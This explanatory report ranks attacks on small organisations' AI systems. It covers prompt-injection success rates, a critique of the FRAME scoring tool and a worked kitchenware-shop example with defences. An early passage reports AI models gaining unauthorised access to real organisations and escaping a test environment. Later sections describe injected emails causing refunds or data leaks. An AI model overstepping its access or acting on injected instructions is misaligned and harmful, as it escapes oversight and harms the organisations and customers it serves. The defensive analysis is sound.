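The strength of this case depends on how much effort attacks take, and that effort can fall. An attacker who cannot use gradients can try random changes, keep the best and repeat. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that real attackers could replace the gradient-based search in its experiments with this kind of trial and error, which would take more attempts but no mathematics.

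It would also require feedback, which some systems don't give. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks on models that detect network intrusions are impractical because outsiders can neither see inside the models nor query them. Simple changes made without feedback are a more practical threat to such systems.

AI agents could reduce the skill an attack requires as well as the effort of repeating it. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests and reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. OpenAI had already made a similar disclosure, after its models escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. These incidents show that an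 attack with several technical steps no longer needs a skilled person at every step. They were intrusions into computer systems, so they are not evidence that agents are already carrying out evasion or poisoning.

An assessment that dismisses an attack because "our customers couldn't do that" may be out of date if a customer can ask an agent to do it. But agents also make ordinary attacks easier. Someone who can have an agent compute a subtle change to a refund photograph can also have it generate a convincing picture of a broken vase. If both methods take a tenth of the effort they once did, the fake picture may still be the easier choice. The reduction in effort matters most where the attack has no easy substitute, as with copying the used-car site's valuation model.

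### Measured rates for prompt injection

Prompt injection does not need gradients or inside knowledge, so tests can resemble real attacks more closely. A high success rate in tests would be consistent with the low number of incidents Infosecurity Magazine reported, because few people may attempt the attack.

The rates vary enormously with the setting. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported these results from Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

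| What the model was doing | Safeguards | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding in a restricted environment | None needed | 200 | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Off | Up to 200 | 78.6% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | On | Up to 200 | 57.1% |

The model would seem safe from the first row alone, and almost defenceless from the third. A firm that uses an assistant to book travel on websites should look at the screen results, even if the supplier advertises the coding result. The safeguards helped, but attackers given enough attempts still succeeded more than half the time.

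Later models have done better. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, reports attack success rates of 2.09 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.41 per cent for Claude Fable 5 in coding tests. Testers made 200 attempts per scenario and adapted their attacks as they went. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, matched or outperformed Opus 5 in every prompt injection test that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports.

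Even a success rate of zero applies only to the attacks that somebody tried. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an Anthropic coding agent that resisted all 72 test scenarios, each run ten times. A researcher's small targeted test then succeeded roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time. Running the original scenarios a thousand times each might have made the zero look more precise, but it could not have revealed an attack they didn't include.

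### One per cent, a hundred times

An attack with a 1 per cent success rate can become likely to succeed when repeated, and many attackers can retry at almost no cost. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1 per cent success rate, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent.

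| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The number of attempts can change a ranking. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody tries to make the online shop's assistant send out the customer list this year, and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working. If the attacker tries once, the likelihood of a leak this year is 0.1 per cent. With the £80,000 loss assumed for the shop, the expected loss is £80, far below the £1,200 for doctored photographs. If the attacker tries 100 times, the likelihood is 6.3 per cent and the expected loss is about £5,000, which puts the leak first.

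Readers therefore need to know what a published percentage measures. If the 0.41 per cent for Fable 5 is the share of single attempts that worked, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 56 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts worked, the chance of success over 200 attempts is just 0.41 per cent.

However, real attempts are rarely independent. An average attack success rate of 1 per cent across 100 assistants could mean that every assistant has a 1 per cent chance of failing each time, in which case 100 attempts on each would break into about 63 of them. It could also mean that one assistant always fails and the other 99 never do, in which case any number of attempts would break into only one. A single round of testing could give the same average in both cases.

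The results for Opus 4.6 lie between these extremes. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would reach 79 per cent after eight attempts, and success would be practically certain after 200. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to break than others, so repeating the attack helped less than the formula predicts.

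Large numbers of test attacks can mislead for the same reason. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a red team's many findings may be one attack repeated in different forms (a red team is a group of testers who act as attackers). A thousand near-copies are closer to one test than to a thousand. But a real attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to work than the first.

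An attacker can also spread attempts across many targets. If a criminal sends one malicious email to each of 100 firms, and each email independently has a 1 per cent chance of working, the criminal has a 63 per cent chance of getting into at least one firm. Each firm's own risk is still only 1 per cent. This may be worthwhile for the criminal even if no single firm is an attractive target, so a small firm cannot assume that it is too unimportant to be attacked.

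Limiting attempts can help as much as improving the model. If the software firm's chatbot blocks an account after five suspicious messages, an attacker with a 1 per cent chance each time has about a 5 per cent chance of success, compared with 63 per cent over 100 attempts. The limit works only if the chatbot recognises the failed attempts and the attacker cannot easily open new accounts. It is harder to apply to an assistant that reads a manager's email, because an attacker can send each message from a new address.

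## FRAME: a questionnaire that ranks attacks for one system

An organisation without specialists has nobody to search research papers for attack success rates that fit its system and attackers. FRAME, which Shapira and colleagues published in August 2025, automates this search. It is meant for owners who know their system but not adversarial machine learning. They fill in a questionnaire, and the software combines their answers with success rates from research papers to score each attack from 0 to 10.

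### The questionnaire

The owner describes the system, chooses a threat actor and then answers 33 multiple-choice questions.

| Group | Questions | Example | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 11 | How severe would it be if an attacker copied the model? | Very low to very high |
| Feasibility (how easily the threat actor could carry out an attack) | 18 | How easily could the threat actor tamper with the training data? | Very easy to very hard |
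| Type of system | 4 | What task does the model perform? | Classification, regression, language model and others |

A language model rewrites the questions to suit the system. One question is about the feedback users get from the system's model. For a shop whose model scores product reviews, the rewritten version explains that reviewers who never see a score can still infer it from where their review appears on the page. Without that explanation, the owner might have answered "no feedback". But the rewriting can also steer people's answers. The shop's version of the question about physical attacks includes a note that such attacks don't usually apply to online platforms. The note is right in this case, but an owner who doesn't know the field would not notice if it were wrong.

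Most of the feasibility answers depend on the threat actor. FRAME ranks attacks for one threat actor at a time, so the used-car site would have to answer the feasibility questions once for its customers and again for a former employee. Shapira and colleagues evaluated FRAME on six systems, and in all of them the threat actor was an outsider with ordinary access, such as a buyer who posts reviews.

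None of FRAME's questions is about whether the threat actor would want to attack, so its scores rank attacks as if someone had already decided to try them.

A developer at the small software firm could answer nearly all the questions, but the letting agency could not, because it does not know whether its chatbot supplier retrains the model from scratch or how the supplier checks the training data.

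The agency would also get the wrong list. FRAME compares 78 attacks, many of which differ only in what the attacker knows or sees. Of these, 56 are forms of poisoning, five are evasion, four are extraction and three are membership inference. None is prompt injection, although the questionnaire offers "LLM" as an answer when it asks about the model's task. The owner of a chatbot could complete the questionnaire and receive a convincing ranking that omits the attack most likely to matter. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) offers a way to score threats to language models, but acknowledges that the scores depend heavily on an analyst's judgement, which the agency lacks.

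### From answers to a score

The software first scores how feasible each attack is. It turns each answer into a number and multiplies the numbers for all the factors that the attack depends on. For example, evasion by trial and error depends on four factors when the attacker works digitally: how easily the attacker can submit inputs, what feedback comes back, how well the system checks inputs, and whether the developers chose the model's input features by hand. Poisoning usually depends on about twice as many factors.

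If every factor scored 0.5, an attack with four factors would have a feasibility of 0.06 and an attack with eight would have 0.004. Poisoning may well be harder than evasion, but part of the gap in their scores exists only because the questionnaire has more questions about poisoning.

The software then takes the logarithm of each feasibility, so that every tenfold difference counts as one equal step, and stretches the results to run from 0 to 1:

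Normalised feasibility = (log of this attack's feasibility − lowest log) ÷ (highest log − lowest log)

The least feasible attack on the list gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1. Shapira and colleagues use the logarithm to stop a few very high values from dominating the ranking.

The success rate comes from FRAME's data set of published attacks. If some records match both the attack and the system exactly, the software uses only those. Otherwise, it relaxes the criteria step by step and gives closer matches more weight. Suppose the closest group of records has an average success rate of 40 per cent and a weight of 3, and a group of looser matches has an average of 80 per cent and a weight of 1. The estimate is then (3 × 40 + 1 × 80) ÷ 4, or 50 per cent.

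FRAME defines likelihood as normalised feasibility multiplied by the success rate. The software calculates it separately for digital and physical attacks, then combines the two. If the digital likelihood is 0.5 and the physical likelihood is 0.2, the combined likelihood is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6. The final score is 10 × likelihood × impact, where impact runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the owner's answers about severity.

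The software sets the score of some attacks to 0, whatever it would otherwise be. If users see only the system's decisions, not confidence scores, every attack that requires confidence scores gets 0. White-box attacks also get 0 unless the threat actor has complete knowledge of the model or full access to it. These rules are the easiest part of FRAME to trust, because the owner can check them against facts about access.

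Finally, ChatGPT-4o writes a scenario for each of the top five attacks. This should help an owner who has never heard of a "black-box transferable evasion attack", but practitioners have had mixed experiences with model-written risk assessments. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025), a study of forestry systems, five participants found parts of one too generic, but six considered it useful. Participants said they would trust it more if it explained how it reached results such as the risk level.

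### Adding an attack can reorder the others

In this invented example, the used-car site considers three digital attacks.

| Attack | Feasibility | Normalised feasibility | Success rate | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion by trial and error | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Extraction | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Poisoning | 0.004 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

Extraction ranks first, although it is only a tenth as feasible as evasion, because the logarithm reduces that tenfold difference to a twofold one. If the site had multiplied the original feasibilities by success rate and impact, evasion would have ranked first, with 0.060 against 0.029 for extraction. Poisoning is possible but scores 0 because it is the least feasible attack on the list.

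Now the site adds a fourth attack, tampering with the model file. Its feasibility is 0.0004, so the scale has to widen to include it.

| Attack | Normalised feasibility | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion by trial and error | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Extraction | 0.67 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Poisoning | 0.33 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Tampering with the model file | 0 | – | 0 |

Poisoning has overtaken evasion, although neither attack has changed. *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (2025) uses the standard term, rank reversal, for a change in the order of the options when the set of options changes. The analytic hierarchy process can have the same problem. Its inventor, Thomas Saaty, and his colleague Luis Vargas defended some reversals as legitimate because a new option can change the context of a decision, according to *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025). That defence doesn't work here,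 because the chance that somebody tampers with the model file has no bearing on whether poisoning is worse than evasion.

*PEJWAK* (2026), a paper on ranking methods, isolates the cause. Adding an option that was worse than all the others on every criterion made three pairs of the original options change places, just because it stretched the scale. Fixing the ends of the scale in advance prevents this. If the site always measured feasibility on a scale from 0.0001 to 1, the scores would be 1.4 for evasion, 4.7 for extraction and 2.9 for poisoning, with or without the fourth attack. But somebody would still have to choose the ends, and that choice can affect the order. Ends of 0.004 and 0.4 would restore the first table, with evasion ahead of poisoning.

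FRAME has a fixed list of attacks, so users will not normally add one, but their answers can also move the ends of the scale. Suppose that tampering with the model file and poisoning both had a feasibility of 0.004 and scored 0. If the site then locked the file away and reduced the feasibility of tampering to 0.0004, the score for poisoning would rise from 0 to 2.4. The owner would see poisoning as a new risk, when only the defence against tampering had changed. If the site made every attack ten times harder, no score would change.

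These effects are weaker if some attack has a feasibility of exactly zero. Zero has no logarithm, so the software adds a tiny constant to every feasibility. That constant sets the bottom of the scale, so its size affects the normalised values. With feasibilities of 0.4, 0.04 and 0, the middle attack's normalised feasibility is 0.82 if the constant is one millionth and 0.62 if it is one thousandth.

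The logarithm also makes the ranking much more sensitive to answers about impact than to answers about feasibility. In the second table, halving the feasibility of extraction would reduce its score from 4.8 to 4.1, but halving its impact would reduce the score to 2.4. An owner who has time to discuss only a few answers with a colleague should therefore choose the ones about impact.

Each ranking has its own scale, so scores for different models are not comparable. The most feasible attack on any model gets a normalised feasibility of 1, however well defended the model is. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an organisation with several models could complete one questionnaire for each and merge the results into a single list, but that list could lead the organisation to address the wrong model first.

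A tool can be designed to rule out some of these problems. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, describe one that gives each attack technique in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue a feasibility level from 0 to 3. They proved formally that strengthening a defence can never raise any technique's level. The tool takes its evidence from files, such as lists of software components and security scan results, so the assessment depends less on what the owner believes. It suits the software firm, which has such files, better than the letting agency. Many techniques tie because there are only four levels, and people still have to decide which defences count against which technique. Huang and colleagues stress that feasibility is not a probability. FRAME's "likelihood" is not a probability either.

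An organisation also can't tell from a score of 6 how much money to spend. *Cyber Risk Quantification for Adversarial Machine Learning Attack* uses Monte Carlo simulation to help organisations plan their security spending, but this method still requires estimates of how often attacks happen.

### How the researchers tested FRAME

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six deployed systems. Three specialists in adversarial machine learning then rated the accuracy of each ranking out of 10.

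| System | Top-ranked attack | Score | Specialists' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring product reviews | Evasion by trial and error | 5.984 | 9 |
| Detecting malicious email | Evasion by trial and error | 7.48 | 9 |
| Steering traffic in a mobile network | Poisoning to plant a backdoor | 7.0 | 10 |
| Ranking product photographs | Evasion by trial and error | 7.48 | 8 |
| Directing a satellite's beams | Evasion by trial and error | 7.389 | 10 |
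| Judging which products fit a search | Evasion by trial and error | 5.984 | 8 |

The review-scoring model belongs to an online shopping platform, which shows the highest-scoring reviews first. The threat actor poses as a buyer, posts several versions of a review and watches where each one appears. Two forms of evasion ranked highest, trial and error (5.984) and the version with a substitute model (5.593). Two attacks that slow the system down scored 2.849 and 2.737, and extraction scored 2.682. The owners strongly agreed with this order. They said that manipulated reviews would damage the platform's credibility, whereas users or administrators would quickly notice a slowdown.

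The average rating was 9 out of 10, but the procedure made approval likely. The developers and researchers who had completed the questionnaire saw the top attacks and chose "agree" or "disagree", so they were partly judging their own answers. If they had said that wrong outputs would be very serious, FRAME would have tended to rank attacks that cause wrong outputs highest, and they would naturally have agreed.

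The specialists also saw FRAME's results before they gave their opinion, and people tend to accept suggestions they are shown. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators saw a language model's suggestions while they labelled texts. The labels chosen by at least three out of five annotators overlapped with GPT-4's suggestions by 81 to 87 per cent on average. Showing the suggestions raised the overlap by 40 per cent or more. Specialists in a security discussion may be harder to sway than annotators, but FRAME's evaluation does not show whether they are.

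The three specialists also rated each system together, so there are six group ratings instead of eighteen separate ones. If one specialist had doubts and the other two persuaded them otherwise, the results would not show those doubts.

The specialists gave one of the top five attacks on the product search model, an attempt to reconstruct its training data, an average of only 2 out of 10 for relevance. Shapira and colleagues counted this as agreement because FRAME had also given the attack a low score. The specialists also recommended adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, since monitoring may catch an attacker who sends thousands. This would be a sensible addition, but the current formula would multiply it in as another factor, which would lower the feasibility score of every attack it applied to.

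A blind comparison would be much stronger evidence. Each specialist, working alone and without seeing FRAME's scores, would read the description of the system and the threat actor, then choose the five most serious attacks from a list of 20 in random order. Somebody choosing at random would match 1.25 of FRAME's top five on average, so matching four would be a real success. The comparison would also show how much the specialists agreed with one another. If they shared only two of their five choices, there would be no expert ranking for FRAME to match.

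Blind checks can give very different results from earlier ones. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), eight annotators checked an automated judge's work without seeing its verdicts. Their labels supported only 46 per cent of the judge's positive verdicts, a large change from an earlier study that was not blind. The annotators agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance. According to the paper, differences in the instructions may explain part of the change.

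A test of FRAME would also need to compare it with a simpler method. FRAME ranked evasion by trial and error first for five of the six systems, and for four of those it ranked evasion with a substitute model second. Bitton and colleagues' eight experts had already placed both among the most severe attacks in 2021. Copying the top of that general list would have matched FRAME's first two places for four of the six systems, without using the questionnaire. FRAME may still be worth the effort for unusual systems such as the mobile network, where it ranked a backdoor first, but the evaluation doesn't show whether that ranking was right.

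The scores also suggest that FRAME used the same success rate for evasion by trial and error on emails, photographs and product texts, although the purpose of the data set is to tailor that rate to the system. The attack scored 7.48 for both the email system and the photograph system, and 5.984, exactly four fifths of that, for both of the systems that read product texts. The simplest explanation is that FRAME calculated the same likelihood for all four systems, and that the owners' answers about impact differed by one step. Nobody outside the project can confirm this, because the researchers kept the owners' answers confidential.

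### Mistakes in the paper

The printed formula for impact gives lower scores to more severe attacks. It takes 1 minus the severity of each kind of harm an attack can do and multiplies the results. An attack that does one kind of harm with a severity of 0.8 gets an impact of 0.2, while one with a severity of 0.5 gets 0.5. Shapira and colleagues write that impact increases with the number and severity of the harms, so they presumably meant 1 minus the product. That gives 0.8 and 0.5 for these two attacks, and 0.9 for an attack that does both kinds of harm.

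The mistake would matter to anyone who rebuilt FRAME from the paper. In the example with three attacks, the printed formula would reduce the score for extraction from 3.6 to 0.9 and put evasion first. The researchers' own software seems to use the intended formula, because in the published rankings, attacks that cause wrong outputs ranked highest for owners who feared wrong outputs most.

The paper's figure for the review-scoring system also contradicts its text. In the figure, an attack that slows the system down ranks first with a score of 5.984, and evasion by trial and error ranks fourth with 2.737. In the text, evasion ranks first. The attack names are in the same order as in a later figure, which shows the ranking after the owners adopt a defence, so somebody probably copied them from there. A reader who trusted the first figure would start by protecting the system against slowdowns.

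That defence is adversarial retraining (training the model on altered inputs). To update a score, Shapira and colleagues multiply it by the attack's success rate after retraining. In their example, an attack scores 6.0, retraining cuts its success rate to 30 per cent, and the new score is 1.8. But the original score already included a success rate. If that was 60 per cent, retraining has halved it, and the new score should be 3.0. Under the paper's rule, even a defence that achieved nothing would lower the score, because an attack that succeeded 60 per cent of the time before and after retraining would drop from 6.0 to 3.6.

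The correct update multiplies the score by the new success rate and divides it by the old one. For the review-scoring system, the paper's rule lowers the score for evasion by trial and error from 5.984 to 1.795, which moves it from first place to fourth. With the correct update, it would still rank above the attacks that slow the system down if its original success rate was below 63 per cent. The owners could therefore be wrongly told that they had dealt with their biggest threat.

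The printed formula has a smaller problem with physical attacks. If the owner answers that they are not possible, every attack has the same physical feasibility, so the highest and lowest logarithms are equal and the formula divides zero by zero. The software presumably treats the result as zero.

The paper's only known version dates from 24 August 2025, and no corrected or journal version seems to have followed.

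An owner who uses FRAME should therefore ignore small differences between scores. For the review-scoring system, the gap between the second attack (5.593) and the third (2.849) is probably meaningful, but the order of the attacks in third to fifth place is not. If the third attack's success rate had been 47 per cent instead of 50, it would have dropped to fifth. As with the other scoring systems, the questions are sounder than the scores. A developer can go through the questions with a colleague, cross out every attack for which the threat actor lacks the necessary access, and write down how much harm each of the others would do.

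## A worked example: one small organisation sets its priorities

This example uses an invented online shop that sells kitchenware and employs 35 people, none of them security specialists. It is a different shop from the one with the doctored refund photographs, and all its figures are illustrative. The operations manager has an afternoon to decide which attacks on the shop's AI systems to deal with first, and can phone the freelance developer who built one of those systems.

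### Listing the systems

The manager starts by writing down what the shop runs.

| System | Where the model came from | Who can send it inputs | What it can do by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service assistant | Rented language model | Anyone who emails the shop | Look up orders, send replies, refund up to £200 |
| Fraud screening | Bought service | Anyone who places an order | Hold an order for checking |
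| Recommender | The freelancer trained it on the shop's own click data | Anyone who browses the website | Choose which products visitors see |

The shop therefore buys two systems and trains the third. The last column matters most, because it shows what an attacker could gain.

The list may be incomplete, so the manager also asks staff which other AI tools they use. According to ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends finding out why people use unapproved tools, because that makes it easier to offer them a safe alternative. The manager learns that someone in marketing has been pasting customer complaints into a free chatbot, which can do damage even without an attacker. Small-business guidance published in January 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber security agency, describes a contractor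 who uploaded names, contact details and health records from a government programme to an AI system. The shop can stop the pasting the same day by paying for an account that keeps its data private, so the manager leaves it out of the ranking.

### Striking out attacks

Six attacks and three systems make 18 combinations, but most of them need no estimate.

| Attack | Assistant | Fraud screening | Recommender |
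|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Treated as prompt injection | Supplier | Struck out: visitors would change only what they see themselves |
| Poisoning | Supplier | Supplier | Kept: fake clicks |
| Model extraction | Supplier | Supplier | Kept |
| Membership inference | Supplier | Supplier | Struck out: the click data contain no names |
| Prompt injection | Kept | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Supply-chain compromise | Supplier | Supplier | The freelancer keeps the software up to date |

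"Supplier" marks a problem that only the supplier can fix, even if the shop bears the loss. The manager notes these entries for the next contract renewals.

The manager would put membership inference back on the list if the assistant's supplier trained its models on the shop's emails. The manager asks, and the supplier confirms that it does not.

Three combinations remain. The manager splits prompt injection into two threats, because an email that triggers a refund and an email that extracts customer data would do very different amounts of harm. That leaves four threats to rank.

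### Naming the attackers

The two injection threats come from an "external-content adversary", Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's term for someone who controls material the model will later read, such as emails or support tickets. A dishonest customer who has read about the trick online could try to get a refund. A criminal who sends the same email to thousands of shops is more likely to want the customer data.

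Fake clicks would most plausibly come from a brand that wants the shop to recommend its kettles ahead of others. One of the shop's competitors might copy the recommender. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) lists possible attackers from hobbyists with few resources to state-sponsored teams. The shop has no reason to plan for state-sponsored attackers.

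The manager can use a rule from the NCSC to work out what an injection could do. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C on the agency's blog, advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. The manager can apply this without knowing anything about language models, by imagining a stranger at the shop's customer-service desk who can press the refund button and search the order database.

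### Estimating the losses

The standard term for the average yearly loss from a threat is annualised loss expectancy. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025) defines it as the loss from one incident multiplied by the number of incidents expected per year, so a £200 loss that happens six times a year comes to £1,200.

The manager doesn't know any of these numbers exactly, so each estimate is a range.

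| Threat | How often in a year | Loss each time | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected refunds | 2 to 12 times | £200 | £400 to £2,400 |
| Data disclosure | 1 to 5% chance | £50,000 to £150,000 | £500 to £7,500 |
| Fake clicks | 10 to 40% chance | £1,000 to £5,000 | £100 to £2,000 |
| Model extraction | 0.1 to 1% chance | £5,000 | £5 to £50 |

The low end of each yearly loss range is the lowest frequency times the lowest loss per incident, and the high end is the highest frequency times the highest loss per incident.

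Breaking an estimate into parts makes it easier to argue about. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for attacks by criminals who use AI, separately estimating the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm. The manager guesses that 20 to 60 emails a year will contain an instruction to issue a refund and that 10 to 20 per cent of them will work, which gives 2 to 12 refunds a year. A colleague in customer service who could not say anything useful about "the likelihood of prompt injection" might still know that 60 emails is far too high.

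The cost of a disclosure is the hardest to estimate, because much of it arrives later. Breier and colleagues separate the immediate impact of an attack from longer-term costs such as lost customers, fines and lawsuits, which can be larger. Lefler's *Bayesian Cybersecurity Loss Forecasting*, a personal project, simulates losses from ransomware. Fines, litigation and damage to reputation make up most of the simulated total at every level of loss. The shop's estimate of £50,000 to £150,000 therefore has to cover these later costs as well as a week of emailing apologies to customers. It should also include the harm to customers whose addresses leak.

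If the manager has a best guess as well as a range, a three-point estimate can combine them. The usual formula adds the low value, four times the best guess and the high value, then divides by six. With a best guess of 4 refunds a year, the result is (2 + 16 + 12) ÷ 6 = 5 refunds, or £1,000. The FAIR Institute's *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk* notes that drafts of NIST's guides to cyber risk mention this technique. The institute is not a neutral judge of such techniques, because it promotes its own method of expressing risk in money, but this one requires only simple arithmetic.

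### Two tiers instead of four places

Ranking the threats by the middle of each range would put disclosure first (£3,000), then refunds (£1,400), fake clicks (£750) and extraction (about £28).

But the ranges for the first three threats all include £500 to £2,000. If the true figures were £1,900 for fake clicks, £1,000 for refunds and £600 for disclosure, the order would be reversed, and every figure would still lie within the manager's range. Only extraction has a definite place, because its highest estimate, £50, is half the lowest estimate for fake clicks.

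The estimates therefore support two tiers, with refunds, disclosure and fake clicks in the upper tier and extraction in the lower. These tiers are less satisfying than a numbered list, but they would stay the same if a 3 per cent chance were really 1 per cent.

### What a simulation adds

Monte Carlo simulation seems able to break the tie. It repeats a calculation with random values from each range, which a spreadsheet can do. As *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) describes, the results of many runs show how often each outcome occurs.

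Suppose every value in each of the shop's ranges is equally likely and the ranges are independent. Disclosure then has the highest expected loss in about 83 per cent of runs, refunds in 15 per cent and fake clicks in 2 per cent.

However, the manager had no evidence for setting the highest chance of a disclosure at 5 per cent. If the maximum is 2 per cent instead, disclosure comes first in only about 51 per cent of runs and refunds in 44 per cent, which is close to a tie again.

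The simulation is more useful for showing how much the shop could lose in a bad year. The average yearly loss from disclosure is £3,000, but the shop will lose nothing in about 97 years out of 100 and at least £50,000 in each of the other three. On the manager's figures, the shop has a 99 per cent chance of losing less than about £117,000 to disclosure in a year (the "value at risk" at the 99 per cent level), and the average loss in the years worse than that is about £133,000 (the "expected shortfall"). The manager should compare these two figures with the money the shop has in the bank.

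The same method has produced much larger published figures. In *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks*, Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack on a machine learning system by ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. They estimated an annualised loss expectancy of about $1.6 million and found that rare losses could be far above the average. They also applied the framework to evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks.

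The $1.6 million figure depends on the assumed likelihood of an attack and a range for its impact. Halving the likelihood would halve the figure.

Since incident records do not yield a yearly rate, the likelihood has to come from another source. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* suggests expert judgement. That is reasonable, but the resulting dollar figure is still an expert judgement.

The shop also cannot scale the $1.6 million down to its own size. *Segment Based Frequency Model*, a thesis from George Washington University, observes that the frameworks security managers use today do not estimate costs by company size. The manager's ranges are rough, but they are specific to this shop.

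### Choosing by the cost of the fix

The manager can decide what to do first without knowing which threat is biggest, because the decision also depends on what each fix costs and how much of the loss it removes.

The cheapest fix is to have a person approve every refund. If the assistant proposes 1,000 refunds a year and each check takes 30 seconds, the checks take about eight hours. At £15 an hour, that costs £125 a year, so the fix pays for itself if it stops one £200 refund.

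If the person catches nine out of ten fraudulent refunds, the check also cuts the loss by 90 per cent whatever the attack success rate. If 10 to 20 per cent of malicious emails succeed, the yearly loss falls from between £400 and £2,400 to between £40 and £240. If a new trick works every time, the 20 to 60 malicious emails would cost £4,000 to £12,000 without the check and £400 to £1,200 with it. For refunds, the manager can therefore ignore how well the supplier's latest model resists injection. The check will also catch some refunds that the assistant proposes by mistake.

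For the approval step to work, the refund software has to enforce it, because an injected email could make the assistant ignore a rule that exists only in its instructions. David C recommends this kind of safeguard, which limits what the system can do without relying on the language model. The person approving refunds should also see the order and the customer's original email, because an assistant that has accepted a false story will repeat it in its summary. Someone who approves forty refunds in a row without looking will not catch nine out of ten improper refunds.

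To limit disclosure, the manager asks the freelancer to restrict what the assistant can look up. David C passes on the principle that a model processing somebody's message should have no more privileges than that person. A customer may see their own order, so the assistant should be able to open that order and nothing else. The sender's address on an email can be forged, so the assistant should also reply only to the address on the order. A successful injection would then expose at most one customer's details, instead of the whole list.

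The next table adds invented costs for all four fixes. We assume that restricting lookups removes 80 per cent of the disclosure loss, filtering clicks removes half the loss from fake clicks, and limiting page requests stops extraction completely.

| Fix | Cost in the first year | Yearly saving | Saving per £1 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves refunds | £125 | £360 to £2,160 | £2.90 to £17.30 |
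| Restrict lookups to the sender's own order | £300 | £400 to £6,000 | £1.30 to £20.00 |
| Filter out suspicious clicks | £600 | £50 to £1,000 | £0.08 to £1.70 |
| Limit page requests to prevent copying | £500 | £5 to £50 | £0.01 to £0.10 |

The savings still overlap, but the decisions are now easy. The first two fixes are worth buying even if every loss is at the bottom of its range, and the last isn't worth buying even if every loss is at the top. Only the decision about the click filter depends on where the losses fall within their ranges, so the manager chooses a cheaper alternative. Once a month, somebody checks the twenty most recommended products, and if a brand has risen sharply for no apparent reason, the freelancer restores the previous version of the model.

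Refund approval comes first, although refunds had a lower middle estimate than disclosure, because it is the measure most likely to be worth the effort and the manager can switch it on that afternoon.

Breier and colleagues describe four responses to a risk: reducing it, avoiding it, transferring it or accepting it. The shop accepts the risk of extraction. It could transfer part of the disclosure loss to an insurer, after checking that the policy covers a leak through an AI assistant. It could avoid injected refunds altogether by removing the assistant's access to refunds and handling them through a website form that applies fixed rules. The form may well be the better choice if most refunds are routine.

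### Would a ready-made questionnaire have done the job?

Several organisations publish questionnaires that could have saved the manager some of this work. *A security self-assessment questionnaire for machine learning-based systems* (Patel, 2021) introduced three from the Finnish security company F-Secure and an EU research project. One is for managers or legal experts, one is for people who build models, and one is for people with solid security knowledge, which nobody at the shop has.

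The questionnaire for managers, *Risk and Impact Assessments*, has 15 questions. The first eight mostly concern existing procedures, such as whether the organisation has carried out a threat analysis. The manager would answer "no" to nearly all of them and learn little. The other seven are more useful because they concern particular attacks. One is whether the model's business value depends on keeping it secret. For the shop's recommender the answer is "hardly", so the manager can rank extraction near the bottom without any arithmetic.

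Breier and colleagues offer questions for each stage of a model's life, such as whether the training data came from trustworthy sources. They combine the scores with simple weights. They dropped pairwise comparison because it would require too many answers from the user. Their framework and Patel's questionnaires predate the spread of language-model assistants, and neither covers prompt injection, which causes two of the shop's four threats.

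Newer checklists have the opposite gap, because they concentrate on rented language models. The Australian Signals Directorate's small-business guidance, written with New Zealand's cyber security agency and an Australian small-business association, ends with a checklist of nine statements. *Smarter Automation, Safer Outcomes* (2026), from the American non-profit Cyber Readiness Institute, gives small firms eight questions to ask the supplier of an AI agent.

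| Questionnaire | Who could answer it at the shop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, for managers | The operations manager | Prompt injection |
| Patel, for model builders and security experts | The freelancer, in part | Prompt injection |
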